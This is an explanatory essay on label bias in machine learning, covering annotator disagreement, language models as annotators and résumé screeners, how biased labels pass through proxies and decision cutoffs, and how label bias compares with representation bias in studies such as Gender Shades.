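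Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) defend simple voting in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, which works out how much error annotators can make before a majority vote stops being the best way to recover the true labels. They argue that experts cost more but their labels are often just as uncertain. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, instead ask annotators which of two items has more of a quality, then turn the answers into scores with a formula from chess rankings. In simulations, this usually recovered the true labels better than voting and was less likely to inflate bias. Comparisons should help most when annotators have different standards, since a strict grader and a lenient one can still agree on which answer is better, but they can't help if both graders rank one group's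 answers too low.

Perspectivists object that a single label discards information. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest for models that learn from disagreement. In one example, four people rated the sarcasm of the reply "hi" from 1 to 6 and gave it 1, 1, 2 and 3. Some models had to predict the distribution of ratings, here 50% for 1 and 25% each for 2 and 3, while others had to predict each annotator's rating.

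Keeping each annotator's answers separate can also improve ordinary predictions. When different people label two similar sentences, the majority label may be "hate speech" for one and "acceptable" for the other. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) proposes a model that learns each annotator's labels separately, which preserves the consistency within each person's answers. The model did as well as or better than standard models on seven subjective tasks, and its uncertainty matched the annotators' disagreements more closely.

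Perspectivism is expensive. Röttger's team estimate that getting a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. Developers also struggle to tell sincere opinions from mistakes when there is no agreed answer, and mistakes are common. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about a quarter of the time. Developers can save money by modelling groups of annotators instead of individuals, but a model of "what women think" can become a stereotype. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes an alternative that groups annotators by how often they agree with each other, regardless of demographics.

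The hardest problem is that a dataset that preserves annotators' perspectives also preserves their prejudices. Suppose ten people grade a recorded interview, and six call the candidate good. A majority vote records "good", while a perspectivist dataset records 60% and who gave each answer. Those records might show that the other four graders mark down every candidate with a foreign accent. But the company must either hire the candidate or not, so someone must decide whether those four opinions should count. Xu and Jurgens found that most fairness tests in this field measure differences between groups without specifying which outcome would be fair.

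The consensus approach suits a decision that needs one consistent rule, provided that whoever writes the rule is willing to publish and defend it. Even then, the individual answers are worth keeping, because a company that saves only the final label can't check later whether its annotators treated groups differently.

### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly give the same instructions to a large language model, which can label thousands of texts cheaply without training examples. These models learned from human writing and feedback, so they might repeat annotators' prejudices. Their developers have also trained them to avoid discrimination, which might reduce the prejudices or reverse them. Recent experiments have found all three results, depending on how the text reveals a person's identity and what the model has to judge.

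Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, collected more than four million yes-or-no judgements from 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one experiment, he changed only the first name in 211 short biographies. The effects were mostly small. Eighteen models called people with typically Black names self-disciplined less often than people with typically white names, by an average of 6 percentage points. But all 19 models called people with Black names hireable more often than people with white names, by 3 points. For Arab names, the increase was 8 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected a bias that outsiders often test for.

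His other experiment used pairs of texts with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American English. Every model favoured the standard version. When asked whether the writer was hireable, the models answered "yes" 31 percentage points less often for African American English. When asked whether the tone was professional, they did so 77 points less often. These questions used only 15 pairs of self-introductions, but the effects were at least ten times as large as most of those for names. A developer who tested the models only by swapping names would have concluded that they favoured Black applicants.

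Some developers ask a model to answer as a member of a particular group, hoping to replace a diverse set of annotators. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) tested this on sexism labels and concluded that simulated personas alone may not capture the differences between human annotators. Xu and Jurgens warn that personas can amplify stereotypes and that models' answers vary less than people's.

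### Language models that grade candidates

When a model screens résumés directly, its answers are decisions. When a company uses those answers to train a cheaper model, they become labels.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to give applicants a phone interview. They used 6,006 real job postings and 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, selected applicants with white names 2.1 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models, released up to April 2026, significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or sex. The trend fits Törnberg's explanation,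 although only one of the models is from the older generation.

In another experiment, men still had an advantage when models estimated pay. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They kept the work history, education and skills the same but changed the name, pronouns, affiliations and a few descriptive words. For example, a man might be "decisive" where a woman was "empathetic". Five models, most of them a few years old, estimated a salary for every version. All five gave men higher salaries on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

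The descriptive words caused much of the gap. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Typically masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and instructions, while a man's name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Removing names from résumés would therefore leave part of the difference in the labels, because men and women are often described in different words, both by themselves and by others.

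The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six freely downloadable models as recruiters. Assertive wording lowered their scores for women, and coded exclusionary wording lowered their scores for candidates who weren't white. The effects came mainly from explicitly stating the candidate's group, so they may be weaker for ordinary résumés, which only hint at it.

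Telling a model to be fair does not reliably prevent bias. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the job. The models then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates.

A vote among several models doesn't solve the problem either, since all 19 of Törnberg's models marked down the same dialect. Developers often check a model's labels against a small sample of human ones, but Törnberg thinks such checks are unlikely to expose these biases. If 10 of 200 texts in the sample are in African American English and the model wrongly marks down three of them, its overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 percentage points, or not at all if the human annotators marked down the same three.

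## How a model turns biased labels into biased predictions

Suppose a firm has two groups of employees, A and B, with 1,000 people in each. All 2,000 have the same qualifications, test scores and experience, and 600 people in each group are good at the job. Managers recognise all 600 in group A but wrongly label 150 of the 600 in group B as not good, a flip rate of 25%. They label everyone else correctly, so 60% of group A and 45% of group B are labelled good employees.

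The skill records are all the same, so they don't help a model trained on these files. If the model can tell the two groups apart, it will give everyone in A a score of 60% and everyone in B a score of 45%, which reproduces the 15-point gap in the labels. But the firm has to accept or reject each person. If it uses the natural cutoff of 50%, it accepts everyone in A and no one in B. It therefore rejects all of B's good employees, whereas the managers overlooked a quarter of them.

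### What a cutoff does to a gap

*Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives a starker example. Recruiters hired 51% of men and 49% of women, and a model given only the applicants' sex accepts every man and no woman. Of this 100-point gap, 2 points come from the recruiters' decisions and 98 from the cutoff. At the firm with groups A and B, the split is 15 and 85.

The firm's decision about B changes suddenly at the 50% cutoff. If f is the flip rate, B's observed rate is 60% × (1 − f), which drops below 50% once f passes one-sixth. If the managers had overlooked 99 of B's good employees, the labels would have been biased but the firm would still have accepted everyone. Two more mistakes would have led it to reject all of B. A cutoff can also hide a large gap between groups, since the firm would accept everybody if the two groups' scores were 90% and 55%.

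But if the firm has only 400 places and gives them to the people with the highest scores, all 400 will come from A, even if managers overlooked only one good employee in B.

Real applicants have different records, which makes the effect less extreme. Suppose people's chances of being truly good are spread evenly from 20% to 100% in both groups, which still gives an average of 60%. If managers overlook a quarter of B's good employees at every level, someone in B needs a true chance of 67% to get a score of 50%. The model then accepts 62.5% of A and about 42% of B, so a 15-point gap in the labels becomes a 21-point gap in decisions. The risk is greatest when the features are weak predictors of who is good. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that in such data even the best possible classifier can predict the same label for almost everyone, although the two labels are almost equally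 common.

Studies of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, disagree about how much models enlarge racial gaps. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, found that Black people in the COMPAS data had risk scores 12% to 19% higher, depending on the method, than people of other races with similar characteristics. Standard models trained on the data made the bias worse, which the researchers attribute to the models themselves. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) used a different measure on COMPAS's own predictions and found almost no amplification at nearly every cutoff. But at every realistic cutoff, the tool still had a large racial gap in how often it wrongly classified people as high-risk, so a model can be unfair even if it doesn't add to the bias in its labels.

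Plecko and Bareinboim want the law to treat the two parts of a gap separately. A court might accept that business necessity justifies a difference in scores that reflects a real difference in outcomes, but still ask whether it justifies the extra difference the cutoff creates.

### How the bias reaches the scores

If nothing in the inputs distinguishes the groups, the model treats all 2,000 people as identical. Managers labelled 1,050 of them good, so everyone gets a score of 52.5%, and the firm accepts them all. The gap between the groups disappears, even though the labels and the cutoff haven't changed. Label bias against a group can lower that group's scores relative to everyone else's only if something in the inputs indicates who belongs to it.

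The managers' mistakes still affect the scores, but they now also lower A's score, from 60% to 52.5%. With a cutoff of 55%, the firm would reject all 2,000 people, including 1,200 good employees.

Deleting the column that records group membership often doesn't stop the model from learning the bias, because other features still reveal the group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this redundant encoding. Suppose the firm deletes the column but keeps addresses, and that 80% of B and 20% of A live in the north of the city. Where people live has nothing to do with their work. Of the 1,000 northerners, 800 are in B and 200 are in A. Managers labelled 480 of the northerners good, and 570 of the 1,000 southerners. The model therefore scores the north at 48% and the south at 57%. The firm accepts the southerners, who make up 80% of A and 20% of B, and rejects the northerners, including the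 200 who are in A.

Isley and colleagues derived a formula for how much label bias gets through. When managers' errors depend on a person's group and nothing else in the file, the formula is

gap in scores = gap in labels × difference in the probability of belonging to A

The probability that someone is in A depends on their features. A southerner has an 80% chance of being in A and a northerner 20%, so the gap between their scores is 15 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 9 points. The model reproduces all 15 points of the bias if the features identify the groups perfectly, and none if they reveal nothing about group membership. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, found the same tendency in experiments on real datasets.

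Isley and colleagues tested their formula on 1,112 applications to a master's programme. They deliberately biased the admissions officers' real scores, which ranged from 4 to 20, by raising men's and lowering women's. Their model had no gender column and used text embeddings, which represent documents as lists of numbers, of the essays, letters, résumés and transcripts. Another model could distinguish men from women almost perfectly from those numbers, with an AUC of 99.6%. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 50%.) Rewriting an application to suggest a man instead of a woman changed the implied probability that the applicant was a man by 0.91, so about nine-tenths of the added bias reached the predictions. When men's scores had an average advantage of 5 points, the first model's top fifth of applicants included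 almost no women.

The researchers also tried removing names, pronouns and other signs of gender from the documents before giving them to the model. The AUC fell only to 81.3%. No single word revealed an applicant's gender any longer, but many small statistical differences between men's and women's applications remained.

*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) reports mixed results from deleting the protected attribute in four policy settings. In two education projects, the models became somewhat fairer but kept some of the disparity, and one of them became moderately less precise. Deleting race from a model about inmates' mental health made it slightly less fair on average. In a housing-safety project, deletion changed neither fairness nor accuracy. One would expect this variation if the other features reveal group membership to different degrees.

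### The cost of removing more features

A developer could go further and delete every feature that reveals the group, but many of these features are also relevant to the job. If more people in B hold a useful professional certificate, deleting it from the data would remove one way for the model to learn the managers' bias, but it would also prevent the model from giving people in B credit for the certificate.

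Removing useful information can even create a bias that wasn't in the labels. When Isley and colleagues trained their model on the original admissions scores, it slightly favoured applications that seemed to come from women, although the officers' scores showed no significant gender gap among applicants with similar qualifications. Probably the embeddings missed some qualifications that were more common among women, and the model used signs of gender as a substitute. The researchers suggest that the same process could explain why Amazon's recruiting tool penalised the word "women's". If so, the penalty could have appeared even with fair labels.

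A firm that removes all information about groups also loses the ability to correct the scores. If it knew who was in B and that managers had overlooked a quarter of B's good employees, it could divide B's score of 45% by 0.75 and recover the true 60%.

### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

Suppose the firm's developer compares the model that can tell the groups apart with the one that can't. The developer can test them only against the managers' labels.

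| Model | Decision | Accuracy on managers' labels | Accuracy on true performance | Good employees in B accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can tell the groups apart | Accepts A, rejects B | 57.5% | 50% | 0 of 600 |
| Can't tell them apart | Accepts everyone | 52.5% | 60% | 600 of 600 |

The difference comes entirely from group B. The managers labelled 550 of its 1,000 people "not good", so rejecting everyone in B agrees with 55% of their labels. But only 400 are truly not good, so rejecting everyone is right 40% of the time. The developer would choose the model that does this because it looks 5 points more accurate overall, although it is actually 10 points less accurate.

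The scores would also pass a calibration check against the managers' labels. A comparison of acceptance rates would reveal a disparity, but the developer could cite the labels as proof that B's employees are less often good.

Researchers can measure how biased labels affect a model when they also have unbiased labels for the same people. *ABCFair* (2024) used a dataset on school performance to compare methods for making models fairer, and trained all the models on the biased labels. When the models were tested on biased labels, greater fairness came with lower accuracy, as developers usually expect. On the unbiased labels, greater fairness came with higher accuracy, and the methods that had seemed to offer the best compromise did worse. *How to be fair?* (2024) describes an earlier study by Wick and colleagues that also found fairness and accuracy rising together on fair data. Some of the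 accuracy that models seem to lose when they are made fairer may therefore be a result of testing them on biased labels.

Not every fairness adjustment will help. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) proved in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* that forcing a model to meet a fairness target calculated from biased labels can make it both less accurate and less fair.

Without unbiased labels, researchers can still ask how wrong the labels would have to be to change a conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for the COMPAS risk-assessment tool. The COMPAS data record rearrests, but judges want to know who committed another crime, and some offenders are never caught. Black defendants in the data were rearrested at a higher rate than white defendants, and supporters of the tool argued that this difference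 explained why its error rates also differed by race.

Fogliato and colleagues assumed that another 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, which would make the true rates of reoffending equal. The effect on the error rates depends on how many of those defendants had high risk scores and how many had low ones. For most of the possible splits, the racial disparities were larger than in the arrest data. The analysis shows that equal rates of offending wouldn't necessarily have made the disparities disappear. It doesn't show that COMPAS was less fair than it looked, because the 12% was an assumption.

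### Random errors, biased errors and more data

The effect of label errors depends on their pattern as well as their number. Imagine that the managers are careless instead of prejudiced and get a random 25% of all labels wrong, in both groups and in both directions. They then label 450 of the 600 good employees "good", along with 100 of the 400 others. The observed rate is 55% in both groups, which is lower than the true 60% but still above the cutoff. In general, if p is the true rate and each label has a chance η of being wrong, the observed rate is

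½ + (1 − 2η)(p − ½)

Random errors move the rate towards 50% but can't push it past 50% unless more than half of the labels are wrong. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves similarly that, with enough data, a model that chooses between two labels makes the same decisions as the best possible model trained on correct labels, as long as no more than half of the labels are wrong. The guarantee requires errors to be equally likely in both directions. If managers instead overlooked a quarter of the good employees in both groups and made no other mistakes, both rates would be 45% and the firm would reject everyone. The groups would still fare equally, and the firm could fix this by lowering the cutoff for everyone.

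With more data, random label errors become less likely to cause a wrong decision, while group bias becomes more likely to cause one. Suppose the firm's files are a random sample from a much larger workforce with the same rates, and the model rejects B whenever fewer than half of the sampled B employees have a positive label. The table gives the chance that the model wrongly rejects B.

| Employees from B in the files | Correct labels | 25% random errors | 25% of B's good employees marked down |
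|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 13% | 82% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

If the errors in the labels are random, a small sample sometimes misleads the firm, but a larger one solves the problem. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, the firm needs about four times as many records to be as sure of the answer as it would be with correct labels. *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) found the same trade-off in theory and in simulations.

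When labels are biased, a small sample occasionally includes enough positive labels from B that the firm makes the right decision by luck. A larger sample makes this less likely, because the model's estimate of B's rate tends to be closer to 45%, the rate at which managers give people in B positive labels.

Biased errors are also harder to spot than random ones. A random mistake often stands out because the label differs from those of similar employees. But *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (2018) notes that data with systematic errors look consistent. If managers regularly mark down a certain kind of employee, those employees' labels will agree with each other.

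### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that when the label is a proxy, adding a feature to a model can improve its predictions of the proxy and worsen its predictions of the true outcome. Developers run this risk when they give a model every feature they have, as they often do, assuming it can ignore the useless ones.

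Y is again the recorded label, here a proxy, and Y* the true one. A simple model uses the features X, and a complex model also uses Z. Their scores, S_X and S_XZ, are the best possible predictions of the proxy from those features. The theorem gives the change in average squared error, measured against the true label, when a developer adds Z:

E[(S_XZ − Y*)²] − E[(S_X − Y*)²] = {E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)]} − 2 E[Cov(S_XZ, Y* | X)]

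The part in braces is the improvement in predicting the proxy, and it is never negative. The covariance in the last term measures whether the complex model's scores rise and fall with the truth among people with the same X. If they don't, the last term can't offset the part in braces, and every improvement in predicting the proxy makes the predictions of the truth worse.

In the simple case of the firm with groups A and B, everyone has the same X, and Z is the person's group, which is unrelated to true performance. Adding Z to the model reduces the squared error against the managers' labels by 0.0056 and raises the squared error against true performance by the same amount.

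If a single extra feature enters the model linearly, a developer should leave it out when, among people with the same other features, it has no correlation with the true outcome or its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs. When the signs match, by the same algebra, the feature helps only if its covariance with the true outcome is more than half its covariance with the proxy.

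Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the theorem with arrests. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offenders, so that person probably committed fewer crimes to get the same record, and will probably commit fewer in future. The heavy policing still makes a future arrest more likely for that person than for the other. A model trained on arrests will therefore use the neighbourhood to raise the person's score, when a score meant to measure the risk of crime should be lower.

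The same could happen with supervisors' ratings. If two employees have the same rating, the one with the harsher manager has probably done better work. But if both keep their managers, that employee will probably get the lower rating next year. Adding "department" to the features could then make a model better at predicting ratings but worse at predicting who is a good employee.

This argument assumes that the neighbourhood has little effect on crime itself. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues varied that effect in a simulation where every other link had a strength of 0.4. Their supplementary equations imply that the simple model predicts behaviour better until the neighbourhood's effect reaches about 0.38. They also imply that the usual advice is right, and more information doesn't hurt, when the proxy is just the true outcome plus random noise unrelated to any feature.

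The researchers also tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. A simple model predicted future arrests from age and past arrests, and a complex one also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed area. The data included actual rearrests but not who had committed further crimes, so the researchers simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The simple model predicted this simulated offending better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and arrest record, while the complex model did better when they were sufficiently more likely to offend.

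Their other case study used the synthetic health data that Obermeyer's team had released, which include a more direct measure of need. Both models learned to predict a patient's future costs. The complex model used 150 features, including past costs, race, sex and age, while the simple model used only the 128 that described current health. The researchers then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The simple model found more of these patients however many places the programme had, and it also selected more Black patients, even though it was still trained to predict cost.

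Few developers could run that comparison, because most don't have a better measure of the true outcome. They can calculate from their own data how a feature relates to the proxy, but they need an assumption or new evidence to estimate how it relates to the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group of people where possible, and otherwise testing a range of plausible assumptions. In the arrest data, the choice between the two models depends on how much crime goes unrecorded in each neighbourhood, which developers can't learn from more arrest records.

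## Label bias compared with representation bias

More records help when a model has too few examples. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, tell a story about two colleagues. One builds a model that detects heart attacks and notices that it misses more of them in women than in men. It improves when she retrains it with additional records of women who had heart attacks. The other trains a model on human ratings of applicants for laboratory jobs, and it recommends far fewer women than men. He collects many more rated applications from women, but the model's behaviour doesn't change.

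The heart-attack model had representation bias. Its training data contained too few examples of a group, or unrepresentative ones, so it worked worse for that group. The hiring model had label bias. Its training data included plenty of women, but some of them were labeled incorrectly. Suresh and Guttag classify biased labels as a type of measurement bias, which also covers badly measured features.

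Representation bias can arise in three ways. Developers may build a model on one population and use it on another, such as people in a different city or a later decade. They may sample a population perfectly but still have few members of a small group. Pregnant people, for instance, might make up only 5% of a medical dataset on adults aged 18 to 40. Or the sampling may be uneven, as when a hospital has test results only for patients who seemed ill enough to test. An employer's performance records are uneven in the same way, because they cover only the people it hired.

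### Few older workers, or underrated ones

Suppose a firm hires maintenance technicians and rejects anyone whose score is below 50%. Its younger staff include 500 people without a technical diploma, 200 of whom (40%) are good at the job. The older workers learned the trade before the diploma existed, so none of them has one, but 70% are good at the job.

If the firm has only 20 older workers, the model can't learn much about them separately and treats them like everyone else without a diploma. Of the 520 people without a diploma, 214 are good employees, so an older applicant scores 41% and is rejected. With 1,000 older workers in the data, the model could learn that the diploma doesn't matter for people with long experience, and would score them at 70%.

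Suppose managers recognise only half of the good older workers. A model trained on records of 1,000 older workers scores them at 35%, and adding records of another 10,000 would not change that score.

An employer's data can easily have both biases, since managers who underrate older people may hire few of them and rate the ones they have too low. The table shows the score an older applicant would get in each case.

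| Labels for older workers | 20 older workers in the data | 1,000 older workers in the data |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 41% | 70% |
| Half of the good ones marked "not good" | 40% | 35% |

A firm in the bottom left corner has to both correct its 20 labels and collect more records. Correcting the labels alone gains it almost nothing, and only collecting more records of the same kind makes matters worse.

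Suresh and Guttag explain why the remedies differ by dividing the making of a dataset into steps. One step, s, picks people from the population, and another, t, turns the quality of interest into a recorded label. Collecting more data changes s, but the new cases still pass through the same t, so anyone who tries to fix a model by changing s is assuming that t is already acceptable. In their example, a company counts workers' mistakes at several factories but monitors one site more strictly. That site will appear to have worse workers, and the company may respond by watching it even more closely. Adding more of the site's workers to the data won't correct the comparison.

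The two faults also differ in how easily they can be found by testing. The firm with 20 older workers could test its model on accurate records of older technicians from elsewhere and see that it rejects good ones. The firm that underrates 1,000 of them would not find the error by testing on its own records, because those contain the same low ratings.

### Face analysis after *Gender Shades*

A well-known case of representation bias comes from software that guesses whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined IJB-A and Adience, two public collections of faces that developers used for testing. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were women with darker skin.

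The researchers assembled a more balanced set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set. The researchers tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on it. The error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8% with Microsoft's product, 34.5% with Face++'s and 34.7% with IBM's. For lighter-skinned men, it was at most 0.8%.

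An unbalanced test set could have hidden most of this. At IBM's error rates for each group, a test set with IJB-A's mix of people would give an overall error of about 5%, compared with 12% on the parliamentary photographs. Suresh and Guttag use the study as their example of evaluation bias, a fault in the data used for testing. None of the companies had disclosed its training data, so it was an inference that those data also contained too few darker-skinned women. The same pattern appeared among the South African members, whose pictures were consistent in lighting and pose, which makes poor photographs a less likely explanation. All of Microsoft's errors in that group were on photographs of darker-skinned women.

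All three companies released new versions within about seven months of receiving the results. By August 2018, the gap in error rates between the best- and worst-served groups on the same photographs had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. The researchers hadn't given the companies the test set, so the gains probably reflect better software. The improvements show that the task didn't require such large gaps. They are consistent with more varied training data, but a better algorithm could also have contributed. Amazon's product, which the original study didn't cover, had an error rate of 31% for darker-skinned women in August 2018.

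Large differences persist in face recognition, a separate task in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. *FRTE Demographics*, a page of test results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that bad lighting or a badly placed camera often causes software to miss a match between two photographs of one person. It gives under-representation of a group in the training data as one possible cause of false matches between different people in that group.

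NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, gives examples from software that searches a database for a face. One algorithm raised false alarms for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women, while for another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. The database contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave the software more chances to pick the wrong person, but this imbalance explains only a small part of the 200-fold difference.

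More varied data is a sensible remedy for representation bias because developers can usually check the correct label. Buolamwini and Gebru could check a politician's name, title and photograph, and a passport office knows whose picture it holds. Developers have no such record to check whether someone is a "good employee".

### Removing people or changing their labels

Ceccon and colleagues compared label bias and representation bias by deliberately creating each one. They made eight comparisons across seven datasets, using two different pairs of groups in one dataset. In each comparison, they called the group with the lower share of positive labels disadvantaged. A positive label meant the outcome that helps the person, such as a high income, good credit or the detection of a disease that needs treatment.

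To create representation bias, the researchers removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To create label bias, they kept everyone in the data but changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's positive labels to negative. They altered the tuning data in the same way but tested the models on unaltered records. They repeated each experiment ten times and never gave the models group membership as an input.

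The table shows the average equal-opportunity gap, where 0.08 means 8 percentage points in the advantaged group's favour. The last column shows how well another model could guess the group from the remaining features, where 0.5 is chance.

| Data and disadvantaged group | Unaltered | 80% of group removed | All removed | 20% of positives flipped | All flipped | Group predictable (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
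| Adult (income), women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult (income), unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime (local crime rates), non-white communities | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables (employment), non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
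| German (credit), people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions), people with dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

In the Adult dataset of 1994 census records, removing 80% of the women hardly affected the gap. Removing all of them raised it to 0.21, as did keeping them all but flipping a fifth of their positive labels to negative. Flipping all of the women's positive labels cut the share of high-earning women the model identified from 53% to 5%, while its results for men barely changed.

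Across the eight comparisons, removing the whole group increased the gap by a statistically significant amount only for women in the Adult and X-ray data. Flipping 20% of the labels did so in four comparisons, and flipping all of them did so in six. In every comparison, flipping 20% increased the average gap at least as much as removing the whole group.

The gaps barely moved in COMPAS and Folktables, the datasets whose features reveal the group least. In COMPAS, though, the model became much less accurate for both groups. After the researchers flipped every positive label for Black defendants, the share of people who did not reoffend whom the model correctly identified fell from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white ones. The model couldn't easily tell the groups apart, so it applied what it had learned from the altered labels to both. Another type of model, a support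 vector machine, predicted that everyone would reoffend, which reduced the gap to zero. In Folktables, the disadvantaged group is only 11% of the data, so its altered labels had less influence on the model.

Ceccon and colleagues also removed the features that most revealed group membership, one by one, and found that flipping labels then widened the gap less. Removal made a bigger difference in the Adult dataset, where the features held more information about gender. This is better evidence for the role of group-revealing features than a comparison between datasets, which differ in many other ways.

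A final experiment combined label bias with representation bias. In six of the eight comparisons with a fifth of the positive labels flipped, leaving out the disadvantaged group produced a smaller average gap than including it. The explanation may be the same as for the older technicians, where a rule learned from correctly labelled younger workers did less harm than one learned from the older workers' bad labels. But in five of those six comparisons, the difference was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The exception was unmarried people in Adult, whose gap had also shrunk when the researchers removed them without flipping any labels.

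### Is representation overemphasised?

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that fairness research puts too much emphasis on under-representation in training data. Their results support this conclusion for the kind of data they used, but there are several reasons not to extend it to every dataset.

The percentages can mislead about how much data was left. Adult has tens of thousands of records, so the model could still learn from well over a thousand women after 80% were removed. An employer with 20 older workers is closer to the column where the researchers removed the whole group. The researchers also removed people at random, so those who remained were typical of their group. Real gaps in data are seldom random. If a firm has hired only the few older applicants with outstanding records, it has learned little about ordinary ones.

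Leaving a group out of the training data does less harm when the rule learned from everyone else also works for that group. In most of these datasets, that rule apparently worked about as well as one learned from everybody. It didn't for women in the Adult dataset, where removing them from the training data raised the gap from 0.10 to 0.30 with random forests, a more flexible type of model. This may be because the dataset includes whether someone is a husband or a wife. A model trained only on men can learn that husbands tend to earn more, but it has no examples of wives to learn from.

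The comparison also makes a large effect from label bias more likely. Changing a group's positive labels to negative directly teaches a model to reject that group's positive cases, and the equal-opportunity gap measures those rejections. Removing people from the data doesn't push the model in any fixed direction. The researchers did find large effects of flipping labels on other measures, including demographic parity, but those measures also change when a model learns to reject people more often.

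The flips were also unrealistic. The researchers chose which labels to change without regard to anything else in a person's record, whereas a manager's errors may fall mainly on particular groups, such as mothers or people who took sick leave. Those errors would correlate with recorded features and could be easier for a model to learn. No employer labels every good female employee as bad, so the 20% column is more informative than the dramatic results to its right.

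Some of the smaller differences may be chance. The German credit data cover only 1,000 people, which leaves about 11 creditworthy applicants aged 25 or under in each test. Rejecting one more of them would change the gap by 0.09, which is as large as many of the effects in the table.

The "unbiased" test labels were the original labels, including rearrests in COMPAS, which were already a biased measure of crime, and incomes in Adult, which were already a biased measure of skill. The experiments therefore measure the damage from additional bias, and can't show whether including more women in the original data helps or harms a model's predictions of skill.

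Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They suggest that when a developer has only a small amount of carefully labelled data about a disadvantaged group, the data may be more useful for testing a model than for training it. This is consistent with *Gender Shades*, which used a test set of only 1,270 people to reveal errors in the companies' products.

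### When buying more labels makes things worse

Developers who do collect more data rarely choose it at random, because labels cost money. In active learning, an algorithm starts with a few labelled examples and repeatedly selects which to label next. It might choose the cases where its predictions are least certain, or those from the group for which it performs worst. Li and colleagues tested five such strategies on biased labels, including three designed to improve fairness.

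One experiment used the Adult data, with income as the recorded label. The researchers invented a true label to represent something like skill or economic contribution. They randomly chose women with low recorded incomes and made their true labels positive until women and men had the same share of positives. Each strategy began with five women and five men and added one recorded label at a time, up to 200.

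As a strategy designed for fairness acquired more labels, the difference in accuracy between men and women appeared to shrink when measured against the recorded labels, but it grew when measured against the true ones. The recorded labels also made the model appear less accurate for men, when it was actually less accurate for women.

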